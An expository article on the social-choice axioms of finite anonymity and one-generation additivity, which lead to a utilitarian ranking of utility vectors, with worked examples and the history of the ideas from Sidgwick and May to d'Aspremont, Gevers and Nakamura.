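# Finite anonymity and one-generation additivity as axioms of social welfare

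## Utility vectors, social orderings and the two axioms

Finite anonymity and one-generation additivity are axioms of social choice theory, the part of economics and philosophy that studies how to rank outcomes for a society, given how good each outcome is for each member. An axiom here is a condition that an acceptable ranking should meet. Finite anonymity requires that the ranking not depend on who has which level of well-being. One-generation additivity requires that the ranking of two options stay the same when one person gains the same amount in both. Anyone who accepts both axioms, and agrees that a society is better off when everyone in it is better off, must rank societies by total well-being, as utilitarians do, even though neither axiom refers to a total. Economists also apply the axioms to endless sequences of generations, where they bear on climate policy and other decisions with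 very long-term consequences.

### A road or a clinic

Suppose a planner has the money for either a road or a clinic, and that the choice affects three people, Ana, Ben and Cleo. A utility is a number that stands for how well off a person is. With the road, Ana would have a utility of 9, Ben 4 and Cleo 2. With the clinic, Ana would have 5, Ben 5 and Cleo 4. In a fixed order, Ana first and Cleo last, the numbers for each policy form a utility vector, a finite list with one entry per person:

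road = (9, 4, 2)

clinic = (5, 5, 4)

Ben and Cleo are both better off with the clinic, so it would win if everyone voted in their own interest. The lowest utility is also higher with the clinic, at 4, than with the road, at 2. But Ana gains 4 from the road while Ben and Cleo together lose only 3, so total utility is 15 with the road and 14 with the clinic. To choose between these criteria, the planner needs a general rule for ranking lists of utilities, and the axioms limit which rules are available.

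This literature often refers to a planner. In *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (1977), d'Aspremont and Gevers have in mind an ethical observer who judges social welfare, rather than a committee that has to reach a decision, and the utilities in their model are those of individuals as the planner sees them. They return to the difference in a later survey, *Social Welfare Functionals and Interpersonal Comparability* (2001). Designers of a voting procedure have to work with whatever preferences voters have, and must expect some to misreport them. An ethical observer is freer to ask which facts about each person's life ought to count.

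### Orderings and the Pareto conditions

A social welfare ordering is a complete and transitive ranking of all utility vectors of a given length. **u** ≿ **v** means that **u** is at least as good as **v**. The ranking is complete if, for every pair of vectors, **u** ≿ **v** or **v** ≿ **u** (or both). It is transitive if **u** ≿ **v** and **v** ≿ **w** together imply **u** ≿ **w**. When **u** ≿ **v** holds and **v** ≿ **u** does not, **u** is strictly better, written **u** ≻ **v**. When both hold, the two vectors are equally good, written **u** ~ **v**, which economists call social indifference. Indifference is different from being unable to compare two vectors, which would make the ranking incomplete and therefore not a social welfare ordering.

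Transitivity excludes majority rule, one of the planner's options. Take the vectors (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 2). Ana and Ben are better off in (2, 3, 1) than in (1, 2, 3). Ana and Cleo are better off in (3, 1, 2) than in (2, 3, 1). Ben and Cleo are better off in (1, 2, 3) than in (3, 1, 2). Majority rule therefore ranks the three vectors in a cycle, and a planner who followed it could not say which is best.

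Almost everyone who works on these questions wants an ordering to respect unanimous gains. Two conditions express this, both named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto:

- Weak Pareto: if *uᵢ* > *vᵢ* for every person *i*, then **u** ≻ **v**.
- Strong Pareto: if *uᵢ* ≥ *vᵢ* for every person *i*, and *uᵢ* > *vᵢ* for at least one, then **u** ≻ **v**.

Suppose the planner finds a new design for the clinic that would yield (6, 6, 5) instead of (5, 5, 4). Everyone gains, so weak Pareto implies that the new design is better. If the new design yielded (6, 5, 4), only Ana would gain, and the planner would need strong Pareto to conclude that it is better. Some well-known rules, such as maximin, meet weak Pareto but fail strong Pareto. Maximin ranks vectors by their lowest entry alone, so it ranks (6, 5, 4) and (5, 5, 4) equally because both have a lowest entry of 4. Any ordering that meets strong Pareto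 also meets weak Pareto, so a result that assumes only weak Pareto applies to more orderings than one that assumes strong Pareto.

Neither Pareto condition ranks the road against the clinic, because Ana does better with one and her neighbours do better with the other. Most real policies involve the same kind of conflict, so the conditions don't rank them either.

### What the numbers have to mean

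Treating the choice as a comparison of two lists assumes welfarism, the view that once the planner knows everybody's utility under both policies, no further fact about the road or the clinic can change which is better.

*Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* (1999), by Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, gives a precise basis for ranking social alternatives by their utility vectors alone. It considers a rule that ranks the alternatives for any given set of individual utility functions and may also use other information. If the rule covers every possible set of utility functions, a single ordering of utility vectors can reproduce all of its rankings if and only if the rule meets two conditions. First, the ranking of two alternatives must not depend on people's utilities in any other alternative. Second, two alternatives that are equally good for each person must be equally good for society.

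Amartya Sen devised an example to show how much welfarism commits a planner to, which d'Aspremont (1985) discusses in *Axioms for Social Welfare Orderings*. A rich person has a utility of 10 and a poor person 4, and a redistributive tax would change these to 8 and 7. In a second story, the person with 10 is a cheerful, wealthy motorcyclist and the person with 4 is a sick and miserable pedestrian. The motorcyclist rides into a ditch and falls to 8, while the pedestrian enjoys the sight so much that he rises to 7. The utility vectors are the same in both stories, so a welfarist who thinks the tax is an improvement must think the accident is one too. Many people would accept only the first judgment.

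The strength of the objection depends on what utility measures. d'Aspremont observes that it is strongest when utility simply describes pleasure or desire. It is weaker when utility measures how good a person's whole life is, as Blackorby and colleagues recommend, and so takes in health, liberty, understanding and relationships as well as enjoyment. A planner who thinks that gloating adds nothing to a good life would not have assigned the pedestrian a utility of 7. Even on this broader reading, someone who holds that past promises or rights matter apart from their effect on anyone's well-being cannot express that view through any ranking of utility vectors.

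The formal results do not depend on calling the numbers utilities. In their survey, d'Aspremont and Gevers prefer the neutral term "individual evaluation functions" and suggest that the numbers might represent life expectancy or a person's set of opportunities. Each person's number must capture everything the planner considers relevant about that person.

The planner must also be able to compare one person's gain with another's loss. In the example, the road has the larger total utility because Ana's gain of 4 exceeds the 3 that Ben and Cleo lose between them, but this comparison makes sense only if all three scales share a unit. If Ana's units were twice as large, she would have 4.5 with the road and 2.5 with the clinic, her gain would be 2, and the clinic would have the larger total. Blackorby and colleagues make the requirement exact by identifying which changes to the numbers preserve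 the planner's information. If gains are comparable between people and levels are not, the planner may replace each person's utility *uᵢ* by *aᵢ* + *b·uᵢ*, where the starting point *aᵢ* can differ from person to person but the positive scale factor *b* must be the same for all. If the size of the unit also has meaning, *b* must equal 1, and only the starting points can change.

Saying that Cleo with the road is worse off than Ana with the clinic compares levels rather than gains, and it requires a common starting point. Maximin relies on such comparisons, as does its refinement leximin, which compares the worst-off first, then the second worst-off, and so on. In their 1977 paper, d'Aspremont and Gevers read the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem as showing what happens when a planner can compare neither gains nor levels between people. Strong Pareto and the requirement that the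 ranking of two options depend only on those two options then leave only dictatorship, in which one particular person's preferences always prevail.

### Finite anonymity

A permutation π is a rearrangement of the positions in a list, and **u**^π is the vector (*u*_π(1), *u*_π(2), …) that results when the entries of **u** change places accordingly. The axiom is:

Finite anonymity: for every **u** and every permutation π that moves only finitely many positions, **u** ~ **u**^π.

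For instance, (9, 4, 2) and (2, 9, 4) are equally good. Both contain the same three levels of well-being, but in the second Ana has Cleo's level from the first, Ben has Ana's and Cleo has Ben's. D'Aspremont and Gevers wrote in 1977 that what matters is the list of utility levels, "not the names attached to them". The axiom applies only to vectors that are rearrangements of each other, so it does not rank the road against the clinic.

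If the number of people is finite, every permutation moves only finitely many positions, so the word "finite" excludes nothing. The restriction matters when the list is infinite. *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (2026), which treats infinite lists, defines a permutation as finite if there is some generation *T* after which every generation keeps its place. Swapping the first two generations is a finite permutation, but swapping the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on without end is not.

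### One-generation additivity and full additivity

The list **1**₍ₜ₎ has a 1 in position *t* and 0 everywhere else, so **u** + α**1**₍ₜ₎ is **u** with α added to the utility of the person in position *t*.

One-generation additivity is the axiom that, for all **u** and **v**, every position *t* and every real number α, if **u** ≿ **v** then **u** + α**1**₍ₜ₎ ≿ **v** + α**1**₍ₜ₎.

The amount α may be negative. Suppose the planner ranks the clinic above the road, then learns that a separate misfortune will reduce Ana's utility by 4 units whichever policy goes ahead. The clinic now yields (1, 5, 4) and the road (5, 4, 2). One-generation additivity requires the planner to keep ranking the clinic above the road. A planner who uses maximin cannot do so, because the clinic had the higher minimum before the loss, 4 against 2, and the road has the higher minimum after it, 2 against 1.

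The axiom is stated only in terms of "at least as good as", but it also preserves strict rankings and ties. If the planner adds an amount to Ana's utility in both vectors, the planner can subtract it again, and the axiom applies to that step too. So if a strict preference became a tie after the addition, subtracting the same amount would preserve the tie, and the original vectors would have to be tied as well, which contradicts the strict preference.

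The wording here is that of the economist Nakamura (2026), in *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions*, who credits the version for a finite population to Marco Mariotti and Roberto Veneziani in a paper of 2013. An older and more common condition allows everyone's utility to change at once:

Full additivity: for all **u**, **v** and **w**, if **u** ≿ **v** then **u** + **w** ≿ **v** + **w**.

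Let **w** be (−4, 1, 3). Adding it to the clinic's vector gives (1, 6, 7), and adding it to the road's gives (5, 5, 5). A planner who holds that the clinic is at least as good as the road must therefore hold that (1, 6, 7) is at least as good as (5, 5, 5). This is less obvious than the case in which only Ana's utility changed, and a planner who favored the clinic for the sake of the worst-off person may well be unhappy with it. But for three people, one-generation additivity is equivalent to additivity for any vector. The planner can subtract 4 from Ana's utility, then add 1 to Ben's, then add 3 to Cleo's, and one-generation additivity covers each step. Nakamura notes that the same procedure works for any finite population, but that the two axioms are not equivalent when the list is infinite.

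### Persons and generations

The word "generation" in the name of the axiom comes from the study of long-term policy, where the entry *uₜ* is the well-being of generation *t*. In a finite list, "person" and "generation" both mean a position. The vector (9, 4, 2) could describe Ana, Ben and Cleo, or people alive now, their children and their grandchildren, and every definition above would still apply. Using a single number for a whole generation assumes that the planner has already summarised the lives of its members in some way, and neither axiom covers that step.

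Both vectors in any comparison also have the same number of entries. The axioms therefore do not settle whether it would be good for more people to exist, a question that Blackorby and colleagues address with additional principles. Ranking by the sum of utilities and ranking by the average can differ only when the size of the population varies.

### The result

For any finite number of people *n*, a social welfare ordering meets weak Pareto, finite anonymity and one-generation additivity if and only if

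**u** ≿ **v** exactly when *u*₁ + … + *uₙ* ≥ *v*₁ + … + *vₙ*.

Blackorby and colleagues prove this with full additivity in place of the one-person axiom. They treat additivity as a condition on information, which requires that the ranking not change when the planner shifts the zero point of each person's utility scale. They assume neither strong Pareto nor continuity of the ordering, so a planner who accepts the three conditions has to build the road even without those assumptions.

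## Anonymity in a finite society

Moral philosophers called for impartiality between people long before economists stated it as an axiom. The early versions concern how people should treat each other or how a committee should count votes, and they differ from finite anonymity in ways that affect their implications.

### Sidgwick on impartial treatment

In *Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, Henry Sidgwick (1907) looked for moral principles that are self-evident on reflection, and one that he accepted is a principle of justice. If Ben would be wrong to treat Ana in some way, Ana cannot justify treating Ben that way "merely on the ground that they are two different individuals". If Ana may break a promise to Ben, then Ben may break a similar promise to Ana, unless a difference in their natures or circumstances is a reasonable ground for treating the cases differently. Sidgwick admitted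 that the principle does not give complete guidance, but it puts the burden of proof on anyone who treats others in a way he would complain of if they treated him that way.

This principle is about conduct, and it allows for any relevant difference between people. A second principle is closer to the modern axiom because it concerns the value of outcomes. Sidgwick wrote that, from the point of view of the universe, the good of one individual is no more important than the good of another, unless there is reason to expect more good in one case than in the other. But he thought of the general good as a quantity made up of individual goods, and he concluded that nobody ought to prefer their own lesser good to the greater good of someone else. Finite anonymity does not imply this conclusion. Suppose the planner can raise either Cleo from 2 to 3 or Ana from 9 to 13. Sidgwick's conclusion favors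 Ana, whose gain is larger, while leximin favors Cleo and still satisfies finite anonymity.

Sidgwick took the same view of time within a single life, holding that a moment counts neither more nor less just because it comes later. The economists Frank Ramsey and Peter Diamond later took up the corresponding question about generations.

### May on equal votes

The first formal condition of this kind in social choice theory came from the study of voting. *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, by the mathematician Kenneth May (1952), considers a group choosing between two alternatives, x and y. Each member votes 1 for x, −1 for y or 0 for indifference, and the group's decision is also 1, −1 or 0. *Kenneth O. May* (Hansen 2009) states the theorem as follows. A decision rule is simple majority rule if and only if it meets four conditions. It must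 give exactly one result for every combination of votes. It must be "egalitarian", meaning the result stays the same when members exchange votes. It must be neutral, meaning the result reverses when every vote reverses. And it must be positively responsive, meaning that if the group is indifferent or favors x, and one member then moves towards x, the group must favor x.

The egalitarian condition is anonymity for votes, so only the number of votes of each kind can matter. Neutrality, which is easily confused with it, requires the same sort of symmetry between the alternatives. For each condition, Hansen gives a rule that violates only that one. Counting the first member's vote twice violates anonymity but still treats x and y alike. Requiring a two-thirds majority for x violates neutrality by favoring y, though all voters are still treated alike.

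May's condition requires only that exchanging votes leave the group's decision between x and y unchanged. It is weaker than finite anonymity in that it does not require the group to be indifferent between two outcomes that contain the same utilities in a different order. For example, majority rule meets May's condition but ranks (2, 3, 1) above (1, 2, 3), two vectors that finite anonymity makes equally good.

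### Suppes and Sen on changing places

In *Some Formal Models of Grading Principles*, the philosopher Patrick Suppes (1966) compared outcomes by imagining that people change places. He worked with two people, each of whom ranks all the positions that either might occupy. For example, a man might judge it better for his equally well-off neighbor to receive a thousand dollars than to receive fifty himself.

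Suppes then defined "more just than" relative to one person's ranking. Outcome x is more just than y if that person ranks both positions in x at least as high as the positions in y they are paired with, and at least one higher. The person may pair the positions directly (my place in x with my place in y) or crosswise (my place in x with yours in y). The definition uses no utility numbers.

Suppes applied his condition to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects each decide whether to confess. If neither confesses, both get a minor punishment. If both confess, both get a reduced sentence, which is worse. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets the maximum sentence. Under Suppes's condition, the outcome in which neither confesses is more just than the one in which both do. The two outcomes in which only one confesses cannot be compared with either of these or with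 each other, whereas today's anonymity axiom would make those two equally good. Suppes acknowledged the "structural weakness" of his theory and doubted that anyone could build an elaborate account of right action on a relation that leaves so much unranked.

Amartya Sen discussed comparisons of this kind in his 1970 book *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*. The expanded edition (2017) includes a chapter called *Impersonality and Collective Quasi-Orderings*, a quasi-ordering being a transitive ranking that may leave some pairs unranked. d'Aspremont traces both writers' approach to a principle of "extended sympathy", by which a single person judges whether it would be better to be Ben with the road or Ana with the clinic. The problem is whose judgment to use, since in Suppes's model the two people may rank the positions differently, and one may find x more just and the other y. According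 to d'Aspremont, such a theory must either find some ground for treating everybody's viewpoint as the same or give one person a special status, such as that of an ethical observer, which is what a planner with one set of utility numbers does.

### The axiom of the 1970s

In 1977 d'Aspremont and Gevers described anonymity as a well-known axiom. They introduced it as a response to dictatorship, since in the dictator's case "nothing accounts for this privilege, but his name". But anonymity excludes much more than dictatorship. A planner who always counted Ana's utility twice would violate the axiom, even though Ana would not be a dictator because Ben and Cleo could still outweigh her.

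D'Aspremont and Gevers apply anonymity to a rule that ranks options using everyone's utility in every option. If Ana and Ben exchange their whole utility functions, so that each has the other's utility in every option, the ranking must not change. This is May's condition with utilities in place of votes. D'Aspremont and Gevers prove that if the rule also satisfies strong Pareto, and its ranking of two options depends only on people's utilities in those two, then it ranks two options as equally good whenever their utility vectors are rearrangements of each other.

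The proof begins with two people, Ana and Ben. Suppose the rule ranks an option x, with utilities (9, 4), strictly above an option y, with utilities (4, 9). Now let Ana and Ben exchange utility functions, so that x yields (4, 9) and y yields (9, 4). By anonymity, x must still be strictly better, so the rule now ranks (4, 9) above (9, 4). But the other two conditions together imply that only the utility levels matter, not which option they belong to. The rule therefore cannot rank the vectors both ways, and they must be equally good.

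Any rearrangement in a finite society is a series of exchanges between two people, so a transitive ranking that is indifferent to each exchange is indifferent to the whole rearrangement. Majority rule is indifferent to each exchange but is not transitive. It ties (1, 2, 3) with (2, 1, 3), and (2, 1, 3) with (2, 3, 1), because one person gains and one loses in each step. Yet it ranks (2, 3, 1) above (1, 2, 3), because two people gain and only one loses.

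The step about option labels is a form of neutrality that d'Aspremont and Gevers call extended neutrality. They find it more demanding than May's neutrality in one respect, because it makes all other options irrelevant to the ranking of a pair, and less demanding in another, because May's condition excludes any use of utilities beyond the order in which each person ranks the alternatives. A planner who works directly with utility vectors has already accepted extended neutrality, though not anonymity, because a vector does not record whether it came from the road or the clinic.

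### What anonymity and strong Pareto decide

Take (1, 5, 3) and (4, 2, 1). Strong Pareto alone cannot rank them, because Ana does better in the second and Ben and Cleo do better in the first. By finite anonymity, however, each vector is exactly as good as the same numbers in ascending order:

(1, 5, 3) ~ (1, 3, 5)

(4, 2, 1) ~ (1, 2, 4)

The vectors (1, 3, 5) and (1, 2, 4) have the same lowest entry, and the second and third entries are higher in (1, 3, 5). Strong Pareto therefore ranks (1, 3, 5) above (1, 2, 4). By anonymity, reordering a vector's entries leaves it equally good, so (1, 5, 3) ≻ (4, 2, 1) by transitivity. Weak Pareto would not be enough, since the lowest entries are tied. Maximin, which satisfies anonymity and weak Pareto, treats (1, 5, 3) and (4, 2, 1) as equally good.

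The Suppes–Sen grading principle applies to any number of people. One utility vector is better than another if, after both are sorted, it is at least as high in every place and higher in at least one. In d'Aspremont's version, **u** is at least as good as **v** if some rearrangement of **v** is nowhere higher than **u**. If such a rearrangement exists, sorting finds one. The rearrangement pairs each person in **v** with a different person in **u** who is at least as well off, so for any utility level, no more people fall below it in **u** than in **v**. The lowest entry of **u** is therefore at least as high as the lowest entry of **v**, and the same holds for the second lowest and so on. The principle thus ranks one society above another when, for every possible poverty line, the first has no more people below the line, and for some lines it has fewer.

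d'Aspremont also proves that a planner who accepts the principle whenever only two people are affected must accept it for any number. Exchanges between two people produce every rearrangement, and gains to one person at a time produce every Pareto improvement.

The principle often cannot rank two vectors. For example, (2, 3) has the higher minimum and (1, 5) has the higher maximum, so neither dominates the other, however their entries are reordered. (1, 5) has the larger sum, 6 to 5, but leximin ranks (2, 3) higher. The principle cannot rank the road and the clinic either, since their sorted vectors are (2, 4, 9) and (4, 5, 5). One-generation additivity ranks the vector with the larger total higher in all such cases.

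### Impartiality without a preference for equality

Anonymity requires that (1, 9) be as good as (9, 1), but it does not determine whether (5, 5) is better than either. It is therefore not a preference for equal distributions, although it often appears under the heading of equity. D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) show that utilitarianism and leximin both satisfy anonymity and strong Pareto. They trace the disagreement between the two to the information each uses, since utilitarianism compares gains between people and leximin compares levels.

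Even a rule that favors the best-off can be anonymous. Leximax compares the highest utilities first, then the second highest, and so on, so it ranks (1, 9) above (8, 8). Like leximin, it satisfies anonymity and strong Pareto. d'Aspremont and Gevers needed a separate axiom, which they called minimal equity, to exclude it.

Suppes found a similar gap in his own theory. He described two outcomes for two people. In the first, one person gets the best of seven positions and the other gets the worst. In the second, they get the third and fourth best. The second seemed fairer to him, but his relation does not rank the two outcomes, and the decision rule he had built on that relation led to the first.

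### Desert, claims and special ties

Objections to anonymity start from cases where it seems to matter who gets what. Suppose Ana has worked for years to earn a comfortable life and Ben has lived by cheating. With Ana's welfare listed first, anonymity makes (9, 4) and (4, 9) equally good. Many people would think (9, 4) is better because Ana deserves the 9.

One way to respect desert is to give people different weights. Suppes describes an administrator who sets a weight for each individual, presumably on grounds of need or merit, and then compares weighted totals. His example compares two distributions of a desired commodity, (1, 2, 4) and (4, 1, 1), using the weights 2, ⅓ and ⅓. The first distribution has the larger total, 7 against 6, but the second has the larger weighted total, 8⅔ against 4. If the entries were utilities, the weighted ranking would conflict directly with anonymity, because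 the sorted vectors are (1, 2, 4) and (1, 1, 4), so the grading principle favors the first.

Need and merit call for different answers. If the entries are incomes, a higher weight for someone with an expensive illness may only correct for how little well-being she gets from each dollar. Utilities already include that correction. In their survey, d'Aspremont and Gevers discuss a model of pure income distribution in which everyone has an equal right to what is available and nobody can claim special treatment because of personal characteristics. Anonymity for incomes needs an assumption of that kind. Merit is harder to handle, because no measure of how well Ana's life goes will show whether she deserves it.

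In *Intertemporal Social Evaluation*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005) defend anonymity by describing people more fully. In their model each person has a lifetime utility, a birth date and a length of life, and anonymity requires indifference only when all three are exchanged together. The axiom excludes only special treatment based on identity alone, so the planner may still care about birth dates. The same approach can be applied to desert by describing each person with a pair, such as (9, deserving) for Ana and (4, undeserving) for Ben. Exchanging only the utilities gives Ana (4, deserving) and Ben (9, undeserving). This is not a rearrangement of the original pairs, so the richer axiom allows the planner to judge it worse.

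According to this reply, the critic is objecting to welfarism, which discards information about desert before anonymity applies. The reply is right about the source of the disagreement, but it also involves a concession.

Finite anonymity defined on utility vectors alone is no more plausible than the claim that only utility matters, or that the people concerned do not differ in any other relevant way.

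Blackorby and colleagues argue against using the extra information. Suppose the planner ranks one outcome above another just because someone has a different birth date, though everyone's utility is the same in both. If small changes in utility cannot cause large changes in the ranking, the planner will still prefer that outcome after a slight cut in that person's utility, and so will approve a change that benefits nobody and harms someone. The argument applies only to features that can differ between the options. Ana's past work is the same whichever option the planner chooses, so a planner who gives her a higher weight for it can still satisfy strong Pareto.

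Prior claims, such as property rights and promises, can be treated differently. If Ana owns a field and the planner could take it from her and give it to Ben, the two outcomes may be equally good under anonymity. The philosopher Robert Nozick, whose proposal d'Aspremont discusses, held that rights exclude some options beforehand and play no part in ranking the rest. Anonymity can then apply without permitting the seizure. This approach suits rights that nobody may override, but it suits promises less well. Most people think a promise may be broken when keeping it would do enough harm, and deciding how much harm is enough means weighing the promise against utilities.

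Special ties seem to conflict with anonymity. A parent who can help either her own child or a stranger's seems right to help her own, even if the two outcomes are rearrangements of each other. Sidgwick considered this difficulty for his maxim of benevolence and answered that even someone who aims at the universal good ought in practice to be concerned chiefly with a limited number of people, generally in proportion to how close they are. His answer depends on partiality having good effects overall. Someone who thinks a parent's duty does not depend on its effects will reject his answer, but need not reject anonymity. The axiom applies to an ethical observer's judgment of which outcome is better, and a parent can agree that the two outcomes are equally good while denying that this settles which child she should help.

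## Additivity in a finite society

Anonymity and strong Pareto do not rank (2, 3) against (1, 5), but one-generation additivity does. Unlike anonymity, it first appeared as a condition on one person's choices under uncertainty, and economists found ethical arguments for it later.

### From games against nature to social choice

In "Games against Nature" (1954), the mathematician John Milnor studied how to choose an action without knowing how likely the possible states of the world are. He represented the problem as a table with a row for each action and a column for each state, where each cell holds the utility of that action in that state. For example, the actions might be taking an umbrella and leaving it at home, and the states rain and sun. One of Milnor's conditions, column linearity, is that adding a constant to every entry in one column must not change the ranking of the rows. If a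 friend promises someone a present worth 3 units if it rains, whether or not they take the umbrella, the promise should not affect their decision about taking it.

If the columns stand for people and the rows for policies, column linearity is one-generation additivity. Milnor also required that the order of the columns not matter, which corresponds to anonymity. With some further conditions, he derived the Laplace criterion, which ranks actions by their average utility, treating all states as equally likely.

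One of the further conditions was that adding a row must not change the ranking of the existing rows. Without it, minimax regret would also qualify. This rule measures how far each action falls short of the best possible result in each state, and picks the action whose largest shortfall is smallest. Adding a constant to a column raises every entry equally, so the shortfalls stay the same. Social welfare orderings exclude this rule because they rank two vectors without reference to any others.

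Column linearity is arguably easier to accept for states than for people. Only one state will occur, so a gift that arrives only if it rains cannot make up for a bad result if it stays dry. Ana and Ben, however, both exist, and a gain for Ana changes her position relative to Ben's.

The statisticians David Blackwell and M. A. Girshick published a theorem on full additivity without anonymity in *Theory of Games and Statistical Decisions* (1954). If an ordering satisfies weak Pareto and full additivity, there are nonnegative weights, at least one of them positive, such that a vector with a larger weighted total is always better. Equal weights give the utilitarian ranking. Weights of 1 for Ana and 0 for everyone else make Ana a dictator, so additivity alone does not ensure that everyone counts.

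d'Aspremont and Gevers brought the idea into social choice theory in 1977, and they call their characterization of utilitarianism a straightforward adaptation of Milnor's result. Their condition, invariance with respect to individual origins of utility, suits a planner who can compare gains between people but not levels. The ranking must stay the same when each person's zero point moves separately and when the common unit changes. Full additivity covers only the shifts in zero points, so their condition is slightly more demanding. Kevin Roberts developed the same approach in work published in 1980. Blackorby and colleagues call the version with a fixed unit translation-scale measurability.

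For *n* people, full additivity and the one-person form are equivalent. The one-person form is the case of full additivity in which **w** has a single non-zero entry. Conversely, the planner can add **w** to both options one person at a time, as with the road and the clinic, and reach **u** + **w** and **v** + **w** after *n* steps. This argument fails with infinitely many generations because there is no last step.

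The equivalence makes full additivity harder to reject. A critic who objects to it when everyone's utility changes at once must accept that, at some step, making the same change to one person's utility in both alternatives should alter their ranking.

### The egalitarian objection

Egalitarians accept that the ranking of two options can reverse when one person gains the same amount in both. Suppose Ana and Ben are the only people, and the options are (2, 2) and (1, 5). Maximin ranks (2, 2) higher because its lowest entry is 2 rather than 1. Now suppose Ana inherits something worth 3 units to her, whichever option the planner chooses. The options become (5, 2) and (4, 5), and maximin ranks (4, 5) higher because its lowest entry is 4 rather than 2. One-generation additivity rules out this reversal.

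The egalitarian can easily explain this. Before the inheritance, the unequal option would have left Ana worst off, with 1. Afterwards, Ben is the one at risk of being worst off, with 2 to Ana's 5. The planner is just as concerned for the worst-off as before, but that concern now favors a different person.

d'Aspremont and Gevers acknowledge the problem. They write that utilitarianism implies "a complete lack of concern for the distribution of utility levels", and that this feature is built into their invariance condition. They also point out that utilitarians can still favor equal incomes. If each extra dollar adds less to a person's well-being than the one before, and two people differ only in name, total utility is highest when their incomes are equal. This does not answer the objection, however, because the entries in (2, 2) and (1, 5) are already levels of well-being.

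### Arbitrary zero points

The most common defense of additivity attributes the reversal to treating the zero of each person's utility scale as meaningful. Nakamura calls this the dominant interpretation of the axiom. If Ana's and Ben's scales have unrelated zeros, the vector (2, 2) does not mean that they are equally well off. The planner could move Ana's zero down by 3, which would change (2, 2) and (1, 5) to (5, 2) and (4, 5). If a rule then ranks the two options differently, its ranking depends on where the zero is placed, since nothing in anyone's life has changed.

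*Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) gives a practical reason for ignoring zero points. If agents had very different levels of utility before a deal, each agent's gain or loss may be a better guide to the deal's social value than their absolute levels afterwards.

This defense needs a planner who can compare gains between people but not levels. d'Aspremont and Gevers, who formulated the invariance condition, thought it less natural in this context than full comparability, in which everyone's scale has the same origin and the same unit. They concluded that once a planner could compare people at all, any saving in information from choosing one kind of comparison over another was "illusory". A planner who knows that Ana's gain of 4 is greater than the combined loss of 3 for Ben and Cleo must know a lot about their lives, and it is hard to see how the planner could know so much and have no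 idea who is worse off. A life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it is also a natural candidate for a common zero.

If the planner can compare levels, (5, 2) and (2, 2) are different distributions. Ana really has inherited something, so the two pairs of options describe different situations, and the argument from arbitrary zeros gives no reason to rank them alike. An egalitarian can therefore accept additivity for a planner who does not know levels and reject it for one who does.

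### Combining two judgments

Nakamura describes another reading that still applies when levels are comparable, and attributes it to the economist John Weymark, among others. Suppose **u** is at least as good as **v**. Any vector **w** is at least as good as itself. Combining the better or equal parts should give a result at least as good as combining the other two, so **u** + **w** ≿ **v** + **w**. For example, a planner who has chosen between two health policies would not have to reconsider after learning that a pension reform will go ahead regardless.

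However, the parts can interact. Adding (3, 0) to (1, 5) reduces the gap between Ana and Ben from 4 to 1, but adding it to (2, 2) creates a gap of 3. Someone who cares about the gap cannot judge the health policy without knowing what the pension reform will do.

This defense relies on the principle that if **u** ≿ **v** and **s** ≿ **t**, then **u** + **s** ≿ **v** + **t**. For a transitive ranking, this principle is equivalent to full additivity. Full additivity gives **u** + **s** ≿ **v** + **s** and **v** + **s** ≿ **v** + **t**, so the principle follows by transitivity. Conversely, setting **s** = **t** = **w** in the principle gives full additivity. The combination reading explains what the axiom means, but anyone who doubts the axiom will doubt the principle for the same reason.

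Weymark's own axiom, in *Generalized gini inequality indices* (1981), avoids the problem by requiring additivity only for income distributions that place people in the same order from worst-off to best-off. Ben is better off than Ana in (1, 5), while Ana is better off than Ben in (3, 0), so the restricted axiom does not apply to the inheritance. If the extra amount were (0, 3), the options would become (2, 5) and (1, 8), and maximin would still favor the first. An addition that follows the existing order cannot change who is worst off. Maximin therefore satisfies the restricted axiom, as do rules that weight people's utilities by rank in the manner of the Gini coefficient.

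### Non-interference

Ana might object to the reversal on her own behalf. Before her inheritance, the planner chose the option that gave her 2 instead of 1. Afterwards, the planner chose the option that gave her 4 instead of 5, even though her inheritance took nothing from Ben.

Mariotti and Veneziani (2017), in *The Liberal Ethics of Non-Interference*, develop this complaint into a general principle inspired by John Stuart Mill's conception of liberty. If one person's situation changes and nobody else's does, society should not hold the change against that person. The principle does not entitle anyone to compensation. When someone suffers a loss that affects nobody else, society may change its ranking in that person's favor or leave it as it was, but may not change it to that person's disadvantage (Mariotti and Veneziani 2016, *Opportunities as chances*). This holds whether the loss was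 due to carelessness or bad luck.

Alcantud, in *Liberal approaches to ranking infinite utility streams*, formally states the principle in two halves. Suppose **u** ≻ **v**, and then only Ana's utility changes, giving **u′** and **v′**, with Ana still better off in **u′** than in **v′**. Under the Harm Principle, **u′** ≻ **v′** if her utility has fallen in both options. Under the Individual Benefit Principle, **u′** ≻ **v′** if it has risen in both. In either case, her utility need not change by the same amount in both options.

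The sum meets this principle when the changes are equal, because both totals then move by the same amount, but it does not meet the general version. With (3, 2) and (1, 3), the totals are 5 and 4, so the first option is better. Suppose Ana's utility falls from 3 to 0.5 in the first option and from 1 to 0.1 in the second. The options are now (0.5, 2) and (0.1, 3), with totals of 2.5 and 3.1, so the second is better, even though Ana still prefers the first. A utilitarian would say that Ana now has less at stake, because the difference between the options has shrunk from 2 to 0.4 for her but is still 1 for Ben. An equal change in both options would have kept her difference at 2.

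Non-interference limited to equal changes comes close to one-generation additivity. It directly preserves rankings that favor Ana, and it also prevents an equal change from turning a ranking against her into one in her favor. Suppose Ana prefers **u**, the planner ranks **v** above **u**, and an equal change in her utility leads the planner to rank **u** above **v**. Undoing the change is another equal change, so by the principle the planner must still rank **u** above **v**, which contradicts the original ranking. The principle leaves open only cases in which Ana is equally well off in both options, and changes between a tie and a ranking against her.

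Nakamura credits the one-person axiom for a finite population to Mariotti and Veneziani (2013), in *On the impossibility of complete Non-Interference in Paretian social judgements*. Non-Interference is broader than the one-person axiom because it does not require equal changes, but narrower because it protects people only when the ranking is in their favor. The paper notes that some restricted versions of Non-Interference are compatible with standard social welfare orderings.

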